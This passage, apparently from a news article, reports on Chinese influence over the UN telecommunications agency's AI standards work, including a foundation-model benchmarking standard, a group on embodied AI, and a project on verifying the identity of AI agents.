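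Western absence is clearest in the committees that write technical standards. In March 2025, the UN's telecommunications agency adopted what it describes as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that many AI products are built on. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a shared testing system, according to Stokel-Walker. Chinese experts also lead the agency's new group on robots and other AI with a physical body, which will meet next in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the agency's cybersecurity standards group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the agency is, whereas the Chinese "have planned it".

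These standards are voluntary, but they can define what counts as a safe or capable model, and a product that meets them is easier to sell abroad. China shares its influence over them with other countries. The French and South Korean governments, for example, support a project on verifying the identity of AI agents alongside Huawei and China Mobile. Western companies could gain more influence by sending engineers to the working groups, whether or not their governments sign the Geneva declaration.
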